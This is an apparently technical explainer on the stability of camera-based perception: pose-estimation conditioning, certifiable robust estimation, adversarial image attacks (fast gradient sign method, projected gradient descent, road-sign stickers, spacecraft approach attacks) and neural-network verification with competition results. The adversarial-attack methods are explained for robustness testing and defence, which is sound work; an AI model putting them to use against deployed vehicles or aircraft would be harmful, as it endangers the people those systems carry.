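Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistent and Asymptotically Statistically-Efficient Solution to Camera Motion Estimation* that if the camera only turned, it has no direction of travel to estimate, and the Cramér–Rao bound on the error in that direction becomes infinite. Trouble also arises when all the points and both camera positions lie on one ruled quadric, a family of surfaces that includes cones and pairs of planes. Scattered points seldom do, and the most likely bad case in practice is a flat wall.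 When neither problem is present, Zeng and colleagues prove that their estimator's error approaches the Cramér–Rao bound as the number of matched points grows. Their estimator began to outperform other methods at a few hundred points.

### Five points are barely enough

Many systems begin with far fewer matches. The camera's rotation has three unknowns and its direction of travel has two. Each matched pair of image points gives one equation, so five matches are the minimum for a camera with known focal length and image centre. Without that calibration, the minimum is seven.

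The five equations can have up to ten solutions, and small errors are amplified near the point where two solutions merge. The equation *x*² = *a* shows why. When *a* = 0.0001, the solutions are 0.01 and −0.01. They coincide at *a* = 0, and there are no real solutions when *a* is negative. Changing *a* from 0.0001 to 0 moves each solution by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the slope of *x* with respect to *a* is infinite at zero.

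*Condition numbers in multiview geometry, instability in relative pose estimation, and RANSAC* (Fan, Kileel and Kimia, 2023) derives the condition number of both minimal problems and describes the scenes in which it is infinite. It also gives a test that uses only the images. If four of the matches and the fifth point's position in the first image are fixed, the positions in the second image that make the solution infinitely sensitive lie on a curve. In 3,000 simulated problems, the fifth point was on average 0.32 pixels from this curve in the unstable cases and 14.95 pixels in the stable ones. For seven points, a processor can compute the corresponding curve in about 200 microseconds, before solving for the pose.

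A more numerically stable solver reduces the effect of rounding, but the exact solution remains just as sensitive to errors in the pixels. *Fast Iterative Five point Relative Pose Estimation* (2026) describes one five-point method that avoided a tenth-degree polynomial, which made it more stable than its predecessor but somewhat slower. The paper also mentions a Gauss–Newton method, a standard way of refining a least-squares estimate, that became unstable when its curvature matrix was ill-conditioned. Its designers addressed this by using more than five points.

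The usual defence is random sampling (RANSAC), which solves for the pose from many small random sets of matches and keeps the solution that the most other matches support. Engineers use it to remove false matches, but Fan and colleagues found that it can fail even when there are none. With 50 correct but noisy simulated matches, the median rotation error exceeded 10 degrees, and with 150 it was smaller. On real photographs, after they removed every false match by hand, the error exceeded 10 degrees for more than half of the image pairs. They conclude that random sampling also selects well-conditioned sets. *On the Instability of Relative Pose Estimation and RANSAC's Role* (2021) first made this argument.

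Refining the estimate with all the supporting matches does not always correct it. In another test on real photographs, with more than 50 supporting matches per pair, the refined pose was still over 10 degrees off for 36% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of instability because Fan and colleagues chose the matches by confidence score, so some may have been false, and they leave the conditioning of larger sets of matches to future work.

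### False matches and certificates

Unlike a small measurement error, the error from a false match, or outlier, can be any size. Suppose the drone measures the separation of its marks ten times and gets 100 pixels nine times and 60 pixels once, when the detector picks the wrong mark. Least squares returns the average, 96 pixels, so the estimated height is 10.4 m instead of 10 m.

Truncated least squares caps the penalty for each measurement. If the cap is set at an error of 5 pixels, each measurement adds at most 25 squared pixels. The total penalty is then 25 for the answer 100 and 225 for the answer 60, so 100 is clearly better. A search that starts at 62 pixels will still settle at 60, because only the false measurement lies within 5 pixels of the starting point, and small steps don't change the penalty for the other nine. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear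 Least-Squares Solutions* (Jung, Hitchcox and Forbes, 2023) concerns a common remedy, graduated nonconvexity, which starts from a simplified penalty with a single minimum and gradually restores the real one. It works well in practice from poor starting guesses, but isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

A certifiable algorithm either proves that its answer is the best possible or reports how far from the best it might be. Yang and Carlone (2021), in *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, construct one in four steps:

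1. Give each measurement a switch that marks it as true or false, which turns the capped cost into a polynomial.
2. Replace the polynomial problem with a larger convex one, a semidefinite program, whose minimum an algorithm can find from any start. Every candidate for the original problem is also a candidate for the new one, so the new minimum is a lower bound on the original cost.
3. Obtain a candidate estimate, for example from random sampling.
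4. Compare its cost with the lower bound. If they agree, no estimate can be better.

In the example, the candidate of 100 pixels has an objective value of 25. A lower bound of 25 would prove that this candidate is optimal, while a lower bound of 20 would leave open whether a better one exists. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2020) had already combined a convex problem of this kind with a fast search and a fast optimality check.

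In simulations of camera pose estimation from 20 points, Yang and Carlone obtained tight lower bounds with up to 60% false matches. Certification took three and a half minutes on average, and over an hour for 100 points. Both times far exceed the 33 milliseconds between frames, so the method in this form is better suited to checking recorded data than to use in flight.

### Optimal and still wrong

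Suppose the drone is at 100 m and measures a separation of 9 pixels instead of 10. A height of 111 m fits this measurement perfectly. A certificate of optimality would correctly prove that no other height fits the measured data better, but it would not bound how far the best-fitting height moves when the data change by a pixel.

False matches can also make the best fit wrong. When Yang and Carlone estimated a rotation from 30 measurements, 90% of them false, their algorithm returned answers that were certified as optimal but were about 100 degrees off.

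Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, sets out conditions under which an optimal estimate must be close to the truth. One result concerns the estimate that agrees with the most measurements to within a tolerance *c*, in problems where the measurements depend linearly on the unknowns. In terms of the curvature matrix, its error is at most

2*c* / √λ,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of *H* for the worst-placed subset, of a chosen size, of the measurements that the algorithm accepted. Weak geometry therefore loosens the guarantee even for a certified optimum. With the height formula replaced by its slope and a tolerance of one pixel, this gives 0.2 m at a height of 10 m and 20 m at 100 m.

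The result requires somewhat more than half of the measurements to be true, and every minimal set of true measurements must determine the answer. Carlone gives an example where the second condition fails, fitting a plane to 15 points, nine true and six false. Four of the true points lie on a line, so many planes pass through them. One of those planes also contains all six false points, for a total of ten, while the true plane contains only nine.

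Software cannot confirm these conditions from the measurements alone, because it cannot identify which measurements are correct. A large moving vehicle in front of the camera may supply most of the matched points, all consistent with one another, and the best fit then describes the camera's motion relative to that vehicle. For such cases, Carlone examines estimators that return a short list of answers, at least one of which is probably close to the truth. The rest of the system then has to select one.

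## Adversarial images and natural changes as tests of stability

The formula *h* = 1000/*s* has one input, so its slope shows how much a small error in *s* changes the height. A neural network that reads raw images has thousands of inputs, and no short formula links them to its output. Engineers can still look for instability by searching for a small change to an image that causes a large error. A successful search produces an adversarial image, which has been deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make the algorithm err.

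Images also change without an attacker, and attackers do not always work on pixels:

| Kind of change | Where it happens | What decides its form |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | In the camera's sensor | Chance |
| Natural change | In the scene or the camera's position | Light, weather and the vehicle's own motion |
| Worst-case pixel change | In the image data, after the camera | A search for the largest error |
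| Physical object | In the scene | A person who designs it and puts it there |

### Following the gradient

Suppose an algorithm multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is about 2.5 grey levels. The best plan is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds 0.001 to the output, and together they add

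1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

If a decision flips when the output rises by 0.5, this change flips it, although few people would notice 2.5 grey levels.

Random noise of the same size changes the output far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. The chance that noise raises the output by 0.5 is less than one in 10⁵⁰, so random testing would in practice never find the failure. A uniform brightening leaves the output unchanged if half the weights are positive and half negative. Random noise can still do harm where the geometry amplifies it, as Fan and colleagues found with correct but noisy matches.

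In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists how fast the error grows with each pixel value, and software computes it by working backwards from the output. The fast gradient sign method uses it for a single step,

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error),

which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. A network is only roughly linear near the original image, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. (An attacker can also use such a search to lengthen a program's running time.)

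### What an attack can prove

A successful attack disproves a claim of stability, and anyone can check it by running the algorithm on the altered image. It also gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. The drone that measures 190 pixels starts landing when the measurement exceeds 200, so an attack that raises it to 203 shows that the safe radius is below 13 pixels. The slope calculation had already shown that the radius is at least 9.5 pixels.

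A failed attack proves nothing about the images that the search did not try. The hand-written centroid detector is an extreme case. Raising a pixel from level 126 to 127 leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based search never leaves the original image. Yet the centroid jumps as soon as the stray pixel crosses the threshold. A defence that rounds pixel values before they reach a network can also make the gradient zero, so it can appear to work against gradient-based attacks but fail against a search that does not use gradients.

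Random tests can bound the probability of failure. After 1,000 independent draws without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such draws fail. This would be true in the linear example even though a worst-case image exists.

*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) combined attacks and proofs to test a small runway detector. A detection counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes shared more than half of the area they covered together. The tool first attacked each image and, if that failed, tried to prove that no image in the perturbation set could cause a miss. It found a harmful image in 259 of 680 cases, proved 135 safe and left 286 undecided. Attacks alone could not have separated the safe cases from the undecided ones. The high number of failures is weak evidence about better detectors,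 because this one had an average overlap of only 0.52 on ordinary test images, barely above the 0.5 threshold.

### Image classifiers since 2013

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, credits two papers with the discovery that small perturbations can mislead deep networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted the first in December 2013, and Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy posted the second a year later. The most widely studied defence since then has been adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial images during training and teach the network to label them correctly.

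RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the resulting classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a method without settings to tune, which makes it harder for developers to test their own defence with a weak attack. In July 2026, the most robust classifiers on the leaderboard had these scores:

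| Test images | Allowed change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Even the best ImageNet classifier on the leaderboard was wrong on 38% of images when an attacker could change each pixel by 4 levels. On unaltered images, it was 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or the closest available design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it may miss later progress.

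These figures are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might break more images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for each classifier on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. A ResNet-101 labelled 46.5% correctly under 100 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.2% under AutoAttack, so at least 43 images that survived the first attack failed the second. The strongest of the four classifiers dropped by only 1.6 points.

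A defence against one kind of change may fail against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 16 models, tested with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, had worst-case accuracy below that of random guessing.

Robustness near the test images also does not mean that a classifier draws its boundaries where people would. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers in each pair matched people about half the time, but the design makes this likely because the two always disagree. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched a person's choice 67% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time.

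### Pixel attacks on a spacecraft's approach

A pose estimator outputs a position and orientation rather than a class label, so an attacker tries to push its estimate as far as possible from the truth. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, attacked a network that estimates a satellite's pose as another spacecraft approaches it. On unaltered simulated images, the network's average error was 0.49 m in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation.

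They then let the estimates steer a simulated approach, which began 60 m from the satellite and was meant to stop at 10 m, give or take 1 m. The fast gradient sign method altered up to 20 consecutive frames, beginning at one of six distances. With 20 altered frames, the results were:

| ε, as a share of the brightness range | Approximate grey levels | Starting distances from which the spacecraft missed its target |
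|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 6 of 6 |

The network cannot be more stable at 0.1 than at 0.05, because every image within 0.05 of the original is also within 0.1. The attacks that worked at 0.05 were still allowed at 0.1, but the single-step method did not try them because it always moves each pixel by the full amount. The result at 0.01 is therefore also weak evidence of safety, since a search with many short steps might have succeeded there.

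Wang and colleagues also trained a second network to detect altered frames. It was right 99.2% of the time on simulated approaches and 96.3% on laboratory images. Those tests used the same single-step attack that generated its training examples. An attacker who knows about the detector could search for an image that misleads the pose network and also evades detection, and these figures do not measure how well the detector would work against such an attacker.

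### Roll and contrast on a landing approach

Engineers often test how an algorithm responds to natural changes by sampling them. A corruption benchmark applies artificial fog, blur, noise or contrast changes to a set of photographs at several fixed strengths, and reports the error rate for each. Engineers can also use unaltered images, grouped by the conditions in which they were taken. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) grouped 379 flight images by the distance to another aircraft, and found that their detector did worse at long range. Such tests show how average performance varies with conditions, but can miss a harmful combination of conditions that lies between the samples.

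In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) searched for harmful combinations of image changes. In their landing system, a neural network finds the four corners of a runway and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. On 1,000 ordinary images, the median position error was about 200 m, or 6% of the distance to the runway. They rotated 100 images to imitate a banking aircraft, changed the contrast, and counted any error above 1,000 m as a failure.

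Gradient search worked poorly here. If the error has a small peak at 3 degrees of roll and a much higher one at 12, a search that starts at 1 degree climbs to 3 and stops. With up to 10 degrees of roll and moderate contrast changes, gradient search reached a median error of about 500 m, and it often did worse than trying settings at random.

A global search did better. It divides the range of roll and contrast into rectangles, tests the centre of each, and subdivides those that might still contain the largest error. It raised the median error above 1,000 m within two seconds per image. The search made the system fail on 90% of images taken less than 2,600 m from the runway when allowed about 15 degrees of roll. For images taken from further away, it needed about 30 degrees, which airliners rarely exceed.

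Some of these failures are less dangerous than they sound. Theau and Ducoffe record an error of 5,000 m when the network misses the runway completely, but the aircraft can then detect that it has received no position. A failed attack does not guarantee robustness, although Theau and Ducoffe describe the region up to 45 degrees as one of "guaranteed robustness" wherever the attacks fail. At most distances, the gradient search found no failure up to 45 degrees, while the global search found failures at 15 to 30 degrees. The global search gives no guarantee either, because it tests a finite number of settings and nobody has established how fast the error can change between them. The theory behind it also assumes that the network keeps selecting the same candidate runway.

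Natural changes can mislead a detector even when the light is constant. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *GKNet* that networks for locating points on a spacecraft remain vulnerable when the spacecraft is symmetrical or partly hidden. If two ends of a satellite look alike, a slight change of view could make the network swap them and reverse the estimated pose.

### Stickers on road signs

A physical attack has to work from many distances and angles, through a camera the attacker does not control. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published physical attacks on four commercial car models. They designed stickers that keep publicly available networks from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs, then tested the stickered signs with the cars without knowing what software the cars ran. The original papers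 had reported an average success rate of 52% when an attack designed on one network was tried on another. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect.

The other two show why an average is poor evidence of safety. Some attacks hid a sign from a particular car every time, including one attack whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

One likely reason for the many failures is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work in every frame in which the car could detect it. If the sticker works in 90% of frames and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A poster that imitates a sign needs to succeed only once, because the car then keeps the false sign in memory. With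 a success rate of 10% per frame, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

### Do pixel attacks matter for a camera in the open?

Gariel and colleagues, who work on aircraft that detect and avoid other traffic, argue that in open airspace no adversary can systematically alter large parts of the image. The linear example supports them, because an imperceptible attack must change hundreds of pixels in a coordinated pattern, which sensor noise has practically no chance of producing. An attacker who can rewrite the data between the camera and the network could often do more harm by sending the controller a false position. Theau and Ducoffe likewise prefer tests that vary roll and lighting to what they call abstract pixel-wise noise.

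An attacker may need to alter only one object in the scene, not the whole image. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. It also cites attacks that made a detector miss over 70% of objects but had no effect on the driving of the complete system. According to *AD²* (2026), very little work has examined attacks on end-to-end driving systems in which each command affects the next image.

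Like coordinated attacks, natural changes alter many pixels together, and they can also push a network in a harmful direction. Gariel and colleagues require that the output not change suddenly between nearly identical images, but acknowledge that their framework does not directly address this requirement.

Which test is useful depends on what an engineer wants to claim. A successful pixel attack that changes no pixel by more than 4 grey levels is poor evidence of how often an outdoor camera will fail, but it disproves a guarantee for every image within that limit. For an aircraft or a drone with secure data links, searches over roll, light, viewpoint and objects on the ground come closer to the real danger. Anyone with paint can add a third mark to the drone's landing pad, and if the detector picks the wrong pair of marks, the computed height will be wrong even though nobody altered the image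 data.

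## Proving that a network's output holds for every image in a set

An attack can fail even when a harmful image exists. To rule out such an image, a verifier has to analyze the whole perturbation set at once, because it contains far too many images to test one by one.

### The verification problem

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem using a network *N*, a set *P* of allowed inputs and a set *Q* of unwanted outputs. The verifier must decide whether any input *x* in *P* gives an output *N*(*x*) in *Q*. Such an input is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

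For pixel-wise changes to an image *v*, *P* contains every image *x* with

|*x*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

For a classifier, *Q* contains every output in which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. For a height estimate of 10 m with an allowance of 10 cm, *Q* contains every height below 9.9 m or above 10.1 m.

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum *z* through a function. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*). If the sign of every sum were known, the network would reduce to one linear formula, whose lowest value over *P* would be easy to find. Sums that can be either positive or negative make the problem difficult.

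### Three bounds for one small network

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

*y* = relu(*a* + *b*) − relu(*a* − *b*).

The input *a* can be anywhere within 0.3 of 1, and *b* anywhere within 0.3 of 0.5. At the centre, *y* is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Is *y* positive for every allowed input?

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Its simplest form uses intervals. Since *a* runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.8, the sum *a* + *b* lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the difference *a* − *b* between −0.1 and 1.1. After the ReLUs, the first term is at least 0.9 and the second at most 1.1, so *y* is at least −0.2. This bound is correct but too loose to answer the question. It combines a first term of 0.9, which requires *a* = 0.7, with a second term of 1.1, which requires *a* = 1.3, and no input has both values.

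Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping each bound as a formula in *a* and *b*. The sum *a* + *b* is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing. The difference *z* = *a* − *b* can have either sign, so the method replaces its ReLU with a straight line that is never below it on the range from −0.1 to 1.1:

relu(*z*) ≤ (1.1 / 1.2) × (*z* + 0.1).

Subtracting this upper bound from *a* + *b* gives

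*y* ≥ 0.083*a* + 1.917*b* − 0.092.

Both inputs now have positive weights, so the lowest value is 0.35, at *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.2. This proves that *y* is always positive.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If *a* − *b* is zero or more, then *y* = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which is at least 0.4. If *a* − *b* is negative, the second ReLU gives zero and *y* = *a* + *b*, which is at least 0.9. The overall lower bound is therefore 0.4, and it is exact because the network outputs 0.4 at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2.

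With a wider range for both inputs, the relaxation fails too:

| Method | Lower bound on *y*, radius 0.3 | Lower bound on *y*, radius 0.45 | Proves *y* > 0 for every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.417 |
| Splitting on the sign of *a* − *b* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In a larger network, the verifier bounds the whole set first. If the bound is too loose, it picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign, splits the set according to that sign and bounds each half. It discards the halves in which the property holds and splits the others again. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools are converging on this combination of linear bounds and branching, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the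 slopes of its lines to make the bounds as tight as it can.

### Exact solvers

Other verifiers use general-purpose solvers. A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample, here an allowed input with *y* ≤ 0. It first assumes that *a* − *b* ≥ 0. A counterexample would then need 2*b* ≤ 0, which contradicts *b* ≥ 0.2. It next assumes that *a* − *b* < 0. A counterexample would then need *a* + *b* ≤ 0, which contradicts *a* + *b* ≥ 0.9. These two cases cover every allowed input, so no counterexample exists. In a large network, the solver records which combinations of assumptions led to a contradiction and never tries them again. NeuralSAT, one of the competition's tools, works this way and uses bound propagation to detect the contradictions.

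A mixed-integer solver gives each uncertain ReLU a switch *d* that is either 0 or 1. Four constraints describe *r* = relu(*a* − *b*):

*r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *a* − *b*, *r* ≤ 1.1*d*, and *r* ≤ *a* − *b* + 0.1(1 − *d*).

They force *r* to equal 0 when *d* is 0, and *a* − *b* when *d* is 1. The solver then minimises *a* + *b* − *r*. If *d* can take any value between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0.35, the same as with the linear relaxation. Trying *d* = 0 and *d* = 1 separately raises the minimum to 0.4.

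### Why larger networks cost more

Each ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce over a billion. The number of such ReLUs depends on the radius as well as the network, because a wider input range leaves more signs uncertain. Depth adds to the problem because loose ranges from one layer carry into the next, where they make more signs look uncertain than really are.

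No known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases that encode logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems as networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and no known algorithm does. Practical tools rely on most real cases being easier than the worst ones.

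The 2026 competition also showed how much branching contributes. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately used only an attack followed by linear bounds, without branching. It proved 8 of 72 cases for a small object detector, while α,β-CROWN proved 66.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most frequent label. It does not analyse the inside of the network. The guarantee applies to the new classifier defined by this majority vote, not to the original network.

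The vote is stable because the noisy copies of two similar images are hard to tell apart. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy of the image receives the winning label, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the image moves by a Euclidean distance *r*, the probability can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ).

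Even in the worst case, where the network's decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to the move, the label keeps more than half of the votes as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Software has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label "runway", *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With noise of 64 grey levels, the guaranteed radius is then 64 × 2.46, or about 157 levels. On an image of 100 by 100 pixels, this radius covers a change of 150 levels in a single pixel, but only about 1.6 levels if every pixel changes equally, because the Euclidean size of the whole change is then 100 times the change in each pixel.

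The method needs 1,000 ordinary runs of the network per image, however complicated the network's structure, so it suits networks that are too large for the other verifiers. But the system has to take the vote during operation too, within the 33 milliseconds between frames. The network must also recognise a runway through noise of 64 grey levels, which can hide small details. Less noise would make that easier but would shrink the radius in proportion.

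| Method | What a positive answer guarantees | What a negative answer means | What mainly determines the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | The property holds for every input in the set | Nothing, as the bound may be too loose | Size of the network (about two ordinary runs) |
| Linear relaxation | The same | Nothing, as the bound may be too loose | Number and width of the layers |
| Branch-and-bound and exact solvers | The same | A counterexample exists, if the solver finishes | Number of ReLUs with uncertain signs |
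| Randomised smoothing | With a stated confidence, the vote does not change within the radius | Nothing | Number of noisy copies |

### An Airbus runway classifier

Elsaleh and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, tested a prototype that labels what is seen from a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and reads greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly, and the team used Marabou, an exact verifier, to try to prove that the network was robust around those 1,145.

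Elboher and colleagues allowed three kinds of change. Noise lets every pixel change independently by up to ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change scales every pixel's difference from a fixed mean. Brightness and contrast changes each depend on a single number, so they added an input layer that computes the whole image from that number, which lets an ordinary verifier treat that number as the uncertain input.

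| Allowed change | Images | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 (13 grey levels) | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 (26 grey levels) | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 (128 grey levels) | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |

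The noise and brightness counts leave out 48 images whose analysis ran out of time. Marabou's time limit was 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours) per question and 80 hours per image. A successful proof took 315 seconds on average for noise of 0.05 and 1,887 seconds for noise of 0.1, but 70 to 84 seconds for brightness.

The team ran the verifier fewer times because a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius, and a proof at one radius also covers every smaller one. When they combined noise and brightness in a grid of 30 settings per image, they could infer 59% of the answers this way without running the verifier.

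Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can partly filter out a camera's noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the noise set lets 1,024 pixels change separately and includes every uniform brightness change of the same size, so the network cannot do better on it than on brightness. A counterexample in the noise set is also a worst-case pattern, not typical sensor noise. The brightness result is more useful for an aircraft, because the sun can brighten a whole image.

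Each of the 235 proofs covers every image in a set around one photograph, so together they give limited evidence about the next flight. If the tested photographs and future images were random samples of the same kind, about 21% (±2.4 percentage points) of the future images that the network labels correctly would be provable at 0.05. The real uncertainty is larger because frames from the same video are not independent. The next frame of a video also usually lies outside the proved set, since even a one-pixel shift of an edge can exceed the limit.

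Engineers also prepared the classifier's images by cutting a square of 224 by 224 pixels around each object and reducing it to 32 by 32. If the reduction averages blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, a change of at most 0.05 in every camera pixel changes each averaged pixel by at most 0.05, so the proof also holds for the larger image. It does not cover errors in finding the object or centring the square on it.

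### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same cases and hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of cases. The extended track contained most of the harder vision networks, and four of its vision sets moved to the regular track in 2026. These are the results of α,β-CROWN, which won in both years:

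| Set of cases | Number of cases | 2025: proved / falsified / unsolved | 2026: proved / falsified / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 17 / 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| YOLO object detector | 72 | 61 / 0 / 11 | 66 / 0 / 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 / 43 / 2 | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 39 | 11 / 28 / 0 | 11 / 28 / 0 |
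| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 0 |

Small differences between years are not a good measure of progress, because the organisers draw some of the cases afresh each time. Both reports list ideas for future competitions, including cases designed to track progress.

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, so size alone does not prevent verification. Its 18 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and changing a few pixels leaves the signs of most ReLU inputs fixed. The vision transformers have fewer than 77,000 parameters, yet more than a third of their cases remained unsolved. They use functions that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is.

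The transformer cases also illustrate the objection that verifiers prove only tiny radii. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel may change by only 1 grey level out of 255, and the networks are right on only about 60% of unaltered images. However, the designers removed the cases that a simple linear method could prove and those in which a strong attack succeeded, so the 62% success rate describes difficult cases rather than typical ones.

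That selection makes it hard to judge a 2026 result in which a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues repeat the designers' warning that these cases may not expose unsound verifiers, because they contain hardly any counterexamples that could contradict a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and on larger image classifiers for CIFAR-100 it proved 35 cases, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Its transformer result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

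The traffic-sign classifiers did worst, and nobody proved any of their cases in either year. These networks restrict many of their internal values to −1 or 1, which saves memory and energy but makes the network jump at a threshold, much like the hand-written centroid detector. The 45 cases come from three photographs for each of three networks, tested at five radii from 1 to 15 grey levels, which shows how few images some results rest on.

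### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier can have bugs, and one way to look for them is to test it on cases with known counterexamples that ordinary attacks seldom find. In the 2025 version of one such test, all 50 cases had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the test, found every one, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the cases as proved, and another tool, CORA, wrongly reported 18.

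Some tools give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a full proof. NNV, for example, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which estimates a range of outputs from samples. In 2025 NNV reported 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 cases as verified, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's reports were wrong. NNV also succeeded on 71 of the 72 YOLO cases that year, ten more than α,β-CROWN, but those results may not all be proofs either.

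In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular cases and gave one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Good scores on known cases do not prove that either program is sound. The organisers eventually want every "proved" answer to come with a written proof that a much simpler program could check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier that found it.

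### Boxes instead of labels

An object detector returns a box as well as a label, and the box can shift while the label stays correct. A typical requirement is that intersection over union, a measure of the overlap between the true and predicted boxes, stays above 0.5. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues used this requirement for their runway detector.

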